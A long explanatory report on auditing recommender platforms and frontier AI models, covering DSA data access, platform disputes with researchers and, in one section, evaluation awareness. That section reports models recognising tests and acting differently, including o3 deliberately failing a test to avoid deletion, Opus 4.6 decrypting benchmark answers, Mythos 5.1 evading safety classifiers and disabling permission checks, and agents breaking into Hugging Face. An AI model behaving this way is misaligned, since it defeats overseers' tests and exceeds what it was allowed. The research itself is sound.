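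To tell a response to an audit from an ordinary update, an auditor can compare topics:

targeted response ≈ change in topics the audit criticised − change in similar topics it did not mention

Suppose depression videos fall by 60 percentage points and gaming videos by 10. The 50-point difference suggests that the platform targeted depression videos. If both fall by 60 points, the cause could be an ordinary update, a broad response to the criticism or a difference in method between the two audits. Aarne's results look more like the second case, because personalisation was also weak for frisbee golf and cooking.

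The comparison works only if someone measured the same topics in the same way before and after publication, which is a good reason for the continuous audits KInIT proposes. Even a clear targeted drop would not reveal the company's motive. For that, an auditor would need change logs and records of internal discussions, like the documents that showed what Facebook knew about its "angry" emoji reaction. Platforms also change while an audit is running, as Meta's did during its joint study with academics.

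A platform may also recognise test accounts. TikTok suspended some of the Abu Dhabi group's accounts, which auditors can at least see. They would find it much harder to notice that an account was still running but getting an unusual feed. A platform could cause this unintentionally. Aarne's accounts ran on nearly identical computers and shared a few internet addresses, so TikTok may have taken them for a single user. Aarne reports no sign that TikTok intentionally gave them a special feed, but an outside audit could easily miss one. The experiment by Goyal and colleagues showed that a company that deliberately substitutes its answers is even harder to catch.

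If TikTok did respond to the Journal, the audit achieved something for users but made its own findings out of date. Aarne doubts that it achieved much, because someone who seeks out depressing videos could follow the accounts that post them instead of using the main feed, while people with harmless but unusual interests would get a worse feed. Aarne concludes that when a system changes so quickly, auditors may learn more from how the company develops it than from testing any one version.

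### Models that recognise a test

In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one of its own test suites, which tempted models to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations that extreme (quoted in Willison, 2025).

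Anthropic could discard those results because the model had mentioned the evaluation in writing. This is **verbalised evaluation awareness**, in which a model's reply or written reasoning explicitly mentions being in an evaluation. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's long report on a model's test results) distinguishes this from **unverbalised evaluation awareness**, in which white-box methods suggest that the model represents its situation as a test, but nothing in the text mentions one.

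Anthropic looked for signs in a model's activations that it was treating simulated audit conversations as tests. It first removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. In the rest, it applied an activation verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder that describes activations in words, just before each of the model's turns. A language model then checked whether the descriptions referred to a test, as in "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

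The researchers found no awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and awareness of some kind in 7.6 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, reports that awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5 per cent of all turns, only in the text in 0.8 per cent and in both in 0.3 per cent. The model therefore mentioned a test in 1.1 per cent of turns, and an auditor who could read only its text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with detected awareness.

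The internal tool also missed most of the cases in which the model mentioned a test. These made up 1.1 per cent of turns, and the descriptions of the model's activations picked up about a quarter of them (0.3 per cent of turns). One reason may be that Anthropic looked at a single point before each reply, whereas the model may detect signs of a test only while it is writing. The true rate could therefore be well above 7.6 per cent.

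False alarms, by contrast, could make the 6.5 per cent figure too high. As a control, Anthropic applied the same tool to about 2,700 turns from 465 real sessions in which its staff used the model for programming. The tool flagged seven turns, or about 0.3 per cent. If it is wrong this rarely in the simulated audits, nearly all of the 6.5 per cent is genuine. But the audits involved more dramatic situations than everyday programming, and Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common there. If the false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, an invented figure, false alarms would account for nearly half of the turns flagged from activations.

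Only 7.6 per cent of turns showed awareness of being tested, but about 29 per cent of conversations contained at least one turn with unverbalised awareness. Auditors usually judge whole conversations, so the second figure better indicates how many results recognition of a test might have affected.

Anthropic also built a probe by subtracting the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on prompts that openly described a test. It found that the probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions of the model's activations. At least one of the two methods must therefore often be wrong. Anthropic was more confident about the few conversations that both methods clearly flagged. In one of these, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line details, and its reasoning treated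 the customer as a real person in distress, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a safety test.

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested how well they separated test prompts from real ones. The probe they chose for most of their work had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based only on prompt length. If the scores for each kind of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor could set the threshold to catch about 74 per cent of test prompts, but would also flag about 26 per cent of real ones. At that threshold, if one prompt in ten were a test, only about a quarter of the flagged prompts would be tests.

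Many of the probe's errors had an obvious cause, such as real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark questions. As with the probes for tense, the model might not use what the probe finds, so an auditor who wants to know whether a test result is distorted also needs behavioural evidence.

Outside evaluators have also compared what a model can recognise with what it discloses. O'Brien, in a policy paper also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A fall in verbalised awareness is therefore no evidence that a model has become worse at recognising tests. The results also do not prove that the model was hiding anything, because it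 may be able to identify a test without the question arising in most conversations.

### How much recognising a test changes behaviour

The clearest measurement comes from a joint project by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such reasoning.

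Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is evidence that reasoning affects behaviour and does not merely accompany good behaviour. Inserted reasoning may have had a smaller effect because outside text influences the model less than text it wrote itself. The experiment covers only awareness that o3 put into words.

Even so, the figures show how awareness could mislead an auditor. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and takes covert actions at o3's two rates from the first comparison:

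measured rate = 13.2a + 24.2(1 − a)

If the model recognises one test in ten, the auditor measures a covert action rate of 23.1 per cent. If a later version recognises nine in ten, the auditor measures 14.3 per cent. Covert actions seem to have fallen by more than a third, although the two versions behave identically whenever they do not recognise a test.

Anthropic tested the effect of awareness on Mythos Preview by steering. It identified directions in the model's activations associated with being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, and suppressed each of them while the model went through simulated audits. As a control, it also steered with unrelated directions, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The effect of awareness is then roughly

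misbehaviour with awareness suppressed − misbehaviour with an unrelated direction suppressed

Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. It had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. This is fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, although Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, not the released one.

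Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. *The Evaluative Other*, a Gravity7 essay on evaluation awareness, reports that Google DeepMind researchers found no reliable improvement when Gemini recognised that a scenario was artificial. Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or hacking contest. An auditor therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour.

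Tests of ability can also give scores that are too low or too high. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which o3 found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers, which could raise its score.

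### Newer models

Some of Anthropic's later models show more awareness of being tested, but the company has changed how it measures this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised such awareness significantly more often than earlier models. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reported verbalised awareness in line with previous models.

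The company also reported a score based on model internals for Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

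These percentages are much higher than the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, but the figures cannot be compared directly because these count whole transcripts instead of single turns and come from a different method. They do suggest a rise among the four models that Anthropic scored in the same way. cheema objects that the system card includes almost nothing about how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the results look better or worse. The criticism is fair, because a reader cannot correct a test result without knowing the direction of the error. The judge's claim that awareness shaped a choice is also open to doubt, since Karvonen and colleagues found that internal tools often revealed both a cause and its effect but were poor at showing that one led to the other.

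In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider with only black-box access, tried to measure how telling models that they are being tested affects their behaviour. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence at the start saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

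The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well, since it mentioned that somebody was measuring behaviour. A control sentence that asked for honest work without mentioning a test would help separate the two effects. The experiment still gives the direction and size of an effect, information that cheema found missing from the system card for Mythos 5.2.

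### The case for activations and steerable models

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests to tell whether a model might deceive people or escape their control. Evaluators detect a model's awareness of being tested mainly by reading its reasoning, when companies let them see it. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the two organisations expect more capable models to conceal this better. They conclude that evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this affects every black-box result.

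They therefore want evaluators to receive at least the model's full reasoning text, its intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. If a company uses steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested in its own safety tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, outsiders should get the same kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

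The demand for equal access is the strongest part of the case. Anthropic's conclusion that awareness made only a moderate difference to Mythos Preview depends on steering. An evaluator who cannot steer the model cannot check that conclusion, or find out whether it holds for other scenarios or for the version Anthropic released. Apollo Research would benefit from wider access, since it tests models for the leading developers, but that does not weaken this argument.

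The evidence does not show that models are always aware of being tested. Anthropic detected no such awareness in 83 per cent of Mythos Preview's turns, and even if its tool missed three quarters of the cases of awareness, many turns would remain in which the model did not seem to recognise a test. Assuming constant awareness is more sensible as a precaution, because an evaluator without internal access cannot tell which turns those are.

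The experiments also differ in the kind of access they support. In the o3 experiment, the researchers had to read and edit the model's reasoning but did not need its activations. In peralice's experiment, changing the prompt was enough. Black-box methods like this one can make a model more likely to treat a situation as a test. They are much less able to make a model that already recognises most tests less likely to do so, which is the comparison an auditor needs most. Removing written reasoning about the test helps only if the model has written some. If the model recognises the test without saying so, the remaining options are to steer the model or to build a test that it does not recognise.

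Anthropic used steering to suppress the directions at a strength of about a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, roughly the limit before the model began to produce odd output. Some awareness of being tested may survive at that strength, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of that awareness.

It could also overestimate the effect. A model may use some of the same internal information to notice tests and to notice that a user is lying or has a harmful purpose. If so, suppressing its awareness of tests would also weaken its legitimate suspicion of users, and it would help with more harmful requests even if it had never behaved differently under test. The largest increase Anthropic found was in this kind of behaviour. The sentences about trains cannot rule this out, because they have nothing to do with suspicion. A better control would suppress a direction for distrust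 of users that is unrelated to testing, and compare the results.

False positives also cause trouble, because an auditor who discards every conversation that a probe flags will discard some valid tests. The loss may not be random. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe tended to score scripted conversations in which a model acted deceptively as more test-like than honest ones. An auditor who removed the flagged conversations could therefore lose much of the evidence of deception. Reporting results both with and without the flagged conversations is safer.

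### Realistic tests and monitoring of real use

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from ICML 2026, groups the remedies into suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, keeping information about evaluations out of training, and making tests more like real use. Suppressing awareness requires access to the model's internals, and only the developer can change the training data, but auditors can make tests more realistic themselves.

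Some tests for deception could be much more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to four sets of prompts used to test for deception. The probe classed 100 per cent of the prompts in an insider-trading test and 94 per cent of those in a test for deliberate underperformance as test-like, but only 37 per cent of those in a set called AI Liar. They suggest that the AI Liar prompts are shorter and closer to real situations.

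An auditor with samples of real conversations can check whether tests are realistic without access to the model, by training a separate classifier to distinguish the real conversations from the tests. If the classifier's AUROC is near 0.5, it has found no obvious clues. A more capable model may still notice clues that the classifier missed, so the check is more useful for finding unrealistic tests than for confirming that tests are realistic.

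Even a developer with full access struggles to make tests realistic. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, some of them on isolated computers that imitated the settings where people use the model. The company warns that flaws in these imitations can reveal to the model that it is being tested. It sparingly used real sessions as starting points, because a session recorded with one model may look unnatural to another, and using too many could limit the audit to a few situations.

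Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering details of specific evaluations, training tasks and oversight methods out of training data, which would make tests harder for a model to recognise. The idea is plausible, since a model that has never read about a particular test cannot recognise it from memory. However, the model may still work out from an unlikely scenario that it is being tested, and Cam says the case for filtering so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

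Monitoring real use avoids the problem of realism because it studies the behaviour that users meet. In the programming sessions that Anthropic used as a control, Mythos Preview never mentioned being tested. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It also found the model starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored outputs. At that rate, an auditor who ran a few thousand simulated tests would probably not have seen any.

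O'Brien recommends stronger monitoring after release for this reason. But monitoring cannot replace tests of dangerous situations that have not yet arisen. A model that would resist being shut down may go through millions of ordinary sessions in which nobody tries to shut it down, and the logs would contain no sign of the problem. Monitoring also finds some harms only after they have occurred, and an outsider can use it only if the company shares its records.

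## When platforms do not cooperate

A platform that shares no records can also obstruct people who collect evidence from outside. Test accounts and browser extensions run on the platform's own service, under terms the company writes and can change. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers before the EU's law either worked in a legal grey zone, where companies might retaliate, or depended on close collaboration with the platforms.

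### Facebook and two browser extensions

In early August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers had installed its browser extension, which copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook's stated reasons, in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), were that the extension broke the ban on automated collection in its terms and gathered data about people who had never agreed to take part. The company also cited its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook had warned the researchers in summer 2020, before they launched the extension, and later offered them its own dataset on how advertisers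 targeted the 2020 election, which they declined.

Within days, the FTC rejected the argument about its order. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Levine (2021) wrote that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that Facebook had since acknowledged that the order did not require the shutdown. Levine also wrote that the agency does not settle individual disputes, so the letter did not restore the accounts.

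The objection about other people's data is harder to dismiss, because a volunteer can't consent on behalf of everyone who appears on the screen. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*, the researchers replied that they had taken precautions against collecting users' names, ID numbers and lists of friends. Facebook's dataset may well have been more comprehensive than theirs, as Clark claims, but researchers can't use a company's own data to check whether the company left anything out. Facebook's public Ad Library had such a gap in December 2019, when almost half of its British advertisements disappeared days before a British general election.

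In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, released a browser add-on that recorded volunteers' Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people installed it. The data suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing certain kinds of bodies. Facebook denied this. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, because feeds contain pictures of people who had not agreed to take part. It said it would move to "more formal engagement" unless the group resolved the matter.

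AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project on 13 July 2021, saying that an organisation of its size could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had not threatened to sue and had looked for ways for the project to continue. AlgorithmWatch says its server deleted other people's data on arrival, which reduces the intrusion, although the data had still left the volunteers' browsers. Facebook's objection was enough to end the project, so no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

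Both projects used data donated by volunteers. An audit that uses sock-puppet accounts has no volunteers, so a company cannot object that it threatens their privacy. But it still records other people's posts and usually breaks the same terms of service.

### Closed interfaces and a lawsuit

For years Twitter let academics download public posts through a free API, an interface that lets software request data. Elon Musk's company put it behind a paywall in February 2023. *Twitter's API Crackdown Will Hit More Than Just Bots* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reports Musk's argument that charging at least $100 a month would help clear out bots. That explains why the company might charge anonymous developers, but not why it ended free access for academics it could identify. *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) cites a survey in which researchers reported that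 over 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms.

Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, on 14 August 2024. Meta said it wanted to concentrate on a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, designed to meet new regulations and its own privacy standards. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that researchers and journalists had asked the company to wait. Before that year's European elections, the European Commission had warned that CrowdTangle had no adequate replacement. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta is getting rid of CrowdTangle*, Meta responded by adding a dashboard for each EU country but still planned to close the tool in August. For-profit news organisations could not use the new library.

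Auditors can use tools like these to see what people post and test accounts to see what the platform recommends. They need both to tell whether a platform favours one side's videos or just has more of them. This remained unclear in several of the audits of YouTube and TikTok.

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on the platform. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X argued that CCDH had broken the platform's terms by scraping posts, and that the resulting reports had cost X millions of dollars when advertisers left. On 25 March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case under a state law against lawsuits that target speech on public matters, writing that "this case is about punishing the defendants for their speech."

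X appealed, arguing that the case concerned "data security" and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. That argument is hard to accept given the size of X's damages claim, since the advertisers left because of what CCDH published. The appeal court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending its research.

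### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU makes some cooperation compulsory. The strictest duties in the DSA apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. The duties, listed in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), include explaining their algorithms to regulators.

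Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the audit firm, whose report goes to the Commission. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform for data already public on its service, and the platform assesses the request. Under Article 40(4), they can request non-public data, but a national regulator must vet the researchers first. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to minors, or the platform's measures against them.

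Researchers had no practical way to use their right to non-public data until the Commission set out a procedure on 2 July 2025. It did so in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules under the main law. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, summarises what the act added. Platforms must document their data, including how the data are structured and when they changed, and publish information that helps researchers decide what to request. They can provide the data through an API or in a secure environment. The act also created a single online portal for applications.

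Researchers could use this route to request, for example, records of what a platform recommended to users. It gives them a right to data but no right to run or alter a ranking model, so it is closer to outside-the-box access than to white-box access.

### Requests for non-public data

One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it found that the team had failed five of the seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Among other things, it found that the researchers had not proved their status, their independence from commercial interests or their ability to keep the data secure.

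The regulator rejected this request before TikTok had to hand over anything. One rejection is weak evidence of how other applicants will fare, but the route is slow. The decision took about 80 working days, and approval would only have started the next stage. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes that stage. The regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", the platform may ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Under Irish law, a platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may also have to appeal at this point.

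By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. When Matheson wrote its guide around June, the Irish regulator had not issued any reasoned requests, although most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Any access it has approved since then is unlikely to have led to a published audit yet. By comparison, the Abu Dhabi group took about half a year to collect the data for its TikTok audit.

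### The fine on X and the fight over public data

Enforcement has gone further on public data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under the act. Of this, 40 million euros was for X's treatment of researchers, and the rest was for its blue badge and its archive of advertisements. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the Commission's reasoning.

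For the first five months after Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. X turned down researchers outside the EU, and argued that a study of how bad actors use the platform was not a study of the platform's own risks. The Commission rejected both positions. It also held that researchers do not need to belong to an institution to qualify, and that a contract forbidding them to scrape public data contradicts the act.

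X had also objected on data protection and confidentiality grounds, but it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month. That makes confidentiality a poor reason to refuse researchers who have to meet security conditions, though it doesn't prove that selling the data is lawful.

X has challenged the fine in the EU courts, arguing among other things that the Commission's tight limits on seeing and quoting the evidence undermined its defence (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026, *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*). The company also has political support in the US. In January 2026, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision and presented it as secret censorship. This let researchers read the Commission's interpretation of Article 40 before the official version appeared.

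Researchers have meanwhile tried to enforce the right themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a group that studies elections, asked X for public data on the 2026 Hungarian election, and X refused. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide access through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by staff of DRI and its legal partner, gives the winning side's account. X had argued that only individuals count as researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation. The court disagreed, and also held that researchers may sue where they are based, which spares them an expensive case in Ireland.

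The ruling is useful to other researchers, but other German courts do not have to follow it. DRI had lost an earlier case over German elections because the court thought DRI had waited too long to seek an urgent order. By the time it won the second case, about half of the three months before the election had passed. Researchers who want to study an election therefore need to apply early and sue quickly, and few have the budget to do so.

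On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the breaches. European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out what it covers:

- eligible researchers get public data free of charge, after a faster and better screening process
- X's terms no longer forbid those researchers to scrape public data
- the advertising archive gets better search features, more information and an API
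- an external auditor checks the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations

X has six months to do this. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for the audit, and the Commission clarified several points before accepting it.

*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) identifies two gaps in X's commitments. X promised "appropriate volumes" of data, but nobody has defined the term. X will also stop forbidding scraping in its contracts, but it has not promised to stop blocking scrapers by technical means.

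The Commission has also opened cases against other companies. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. AliExpress, a shopping platform, avoided a fine over data access by making binding commitments.

Official access can still leave out much of what users see. Bekavac and Palmieri measured the gap with sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok showed the accounts, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool excludes accounts with too few followers, and that rule alone removed 49 per cent of the Instagram posts. Within weeks, 18 to 23 per cent of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. Political posts became unavailable at about twice the rate.

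Losses of this kind can distort a finding. Suppose a hypothetical feed contains 1,000 videos, of which 200 are political. If 20 per cent of all the videos later disappear, but 40 per cent of the political ones do, 800 videos remain and 120 of them are political. A researcher who used only the official tool would put the political share at 15 per cent, although users saw 20 per cent.

The tools also omit information about how the platform treats a post. TikTok sends 186 items of data about each post to a user's browser but makes only 32 available to researchers. The missing items include many of the labels that record moderation or reduced ranking, which an auditor would most need to find out whether TikTok demoted a video. The companies can reasonably cite privacy for leaving out small accounts, whose owners may not expect researchers to study them, but that argument does not apply to labels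 that the platform itself attaches. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure what was missing only because they had collected their own data from outside.

### What the mandated auditors checked

The annual audits under Article 37 should avoid these problems, because the auditors can inspect code and question staff. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how the auditors used that access. It compares the first published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. The comparison covers three rules that depend on how algorithms behave.

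| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform ranks their feed | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No advertisements based on profiling for known minors | Called the sorting of minors and adults reasonably accurate, without giving figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because a Commission case was under way |
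| No targeting of advertisements by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

These checks measure different things, so readers can't use them to compare the platforms. The law allows the checks to vary because it requires only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and sets no thresholds. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, although the two services differ.

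The checks on sensitive data are the least convincing. Advertisers who cannot select "health" as a category may still reach ill people if the system learns who responds to advertisements for a treatment. Spotify's podcast model still encoded gender after staff had removed it from the inputs. Like a deleted input, a blocked keyword or a missing menu option is weak evidence of what the model has inferred. The auditors could have looked for the inferred trait in the embeddings, or run test accounts with and without an interest in an illness and compared the advertisements. The published reports mention neither test.

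It is also worrying that an auditor who is frank about uncertainty produces a worse result for the client, who chooses next year's auditor. KPMG admitted that it could not assess every change to TikTok's recommender system and reached a negative conclusion on that point, while EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion based on an accuracy claim without figures. Bekavac and Palmieri report that X changed auditors after what they call the only critical report of the first round, although KPMG's negative findings on TikTok suggest it was not the only one. The timing does not prove that X switched because of the report, but letting a regulator appoint the auditor would remove that suspicion.

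Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more technical work. They also studied the first round, when the firms had little experience. Companies published a new round in late 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) have made it searchable in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But in July 2026, Bekavac and Palmieri still found that auditors mostly checked only procedures.

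To supplement these audits, Solarova and colleagues propose sock-puppet tests that run for weeks. They accept that such tests cannot assess a company's security or internal management. The idea is sound, but their worked example has a statistical flaw. They would compare the number of personalised advertisements shown to minors and adults, and conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer. A small audit often finds no significant difference even when a large one exists, so this rule would wrongly flag platforms that comply. It could also miss violations, because minors might get fewer personalised advertisements than adults and still get some. The TikTok advertising audit described earlier used a better baseline, taken from accounts of the same age.

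### What an auditor can still do after a refusal

When a company refuses to help, auditors can still test its platform from outside, but this takes more work and money. They have to replace suspended accounts, repair software when the site changes and perhaps pay for data. X's commercial access costs $5,000 a month. Large universities may be able to afford this and a lawyer, but small organisations may give up, as AlgorithmWatch did. A platform can therefore reduce the scrutiny it gets without winning a court case.

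Researchers' legal risk now depends on whether they study risks in the EU. The Commission reads Article 40(12) as allowing researchers in the EU who meet its conditions to scrape public data without asking first. If the platform blocks them, they have to show that they qualify. Researchers elsewhere can rely on the same rule when they study risks in the EU. For researchers in the US, the outcome of the CCDH appeal will affect how safely they can study anything else. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that British researchers also need better access, because governments keep introducing protections that no one can independently evaluate.

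Boutopoulou's example is a settlement in which Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for American teenagers. An auditor with test accounts could check whether the limit appears and how easily a user can dismiss it. An auditor would need records of real use to find out whether teenagers then spend less time on the app. TikTok's own test of a similar tool became public only through a faulty redaction in a lawsuit.

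Internal inspection stops if the company refuses and nobody can compel it. Outsiders cannot probe a recommender's embeddings or rerun its experiments without the model and the data, and voluntary publication does not solve this when the company leaves out the ranking weights, as X did when it published its code. The remaining sources are leaks, court orders and regulators with the power to demand an explanation. These can produce evidence that test accounts cannot, such as Facebook's internal findings on angry reactions, but an auditor cannot plan a study around a leak, and the legal routes take months or years.

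The two kinds of audit also support each other in a dispute. A regulator who demands internal records needs a reason to suspect a problem, and test accounts can provide one. Once the records arrive, the regulator can compare them with what the test accounts were shown. X's external auditor could make a similar comparison in early 2027 by checking whether the new research access returns the posts that X shows its users.

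## Outside evaluators inside the frontier AI companies

Large platforms admit auditors because the Digital Services Act requires it. The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, have mostly decided for themselves whom to let in. For years they let outsiders do little more than test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Some researchers now think a model's outputs and activations are less important evidence than how the company trained the model, how it uses the model internally, what safeguards it has built and what its staff know. They therefore favour embedded assessments, which place outside evaluators inside the company to examine this evidence.

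### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, makes the general case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, and the paper's eight authors include Charnock, Casper and Tlaie, who had earlier argued for deeper access to the models themselves. They point out that the risks of a frontier model depend on how its developer uses and governs it. Developers run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, on company computers before releasing them to the public. The harm an agent could do there depends on what it has permission to access, whether anything monitors it and whether anyone acts on an alarm. Neither testing the model through an API nor reading its activations would reveal any of this.

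In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research also worries that a model in internal use might tamper with the training of its successor. A company could address part of these concerns by giving outsiders API access to earlier versions of a model, but they could check what its agents had been doing only if it also shared its own records.

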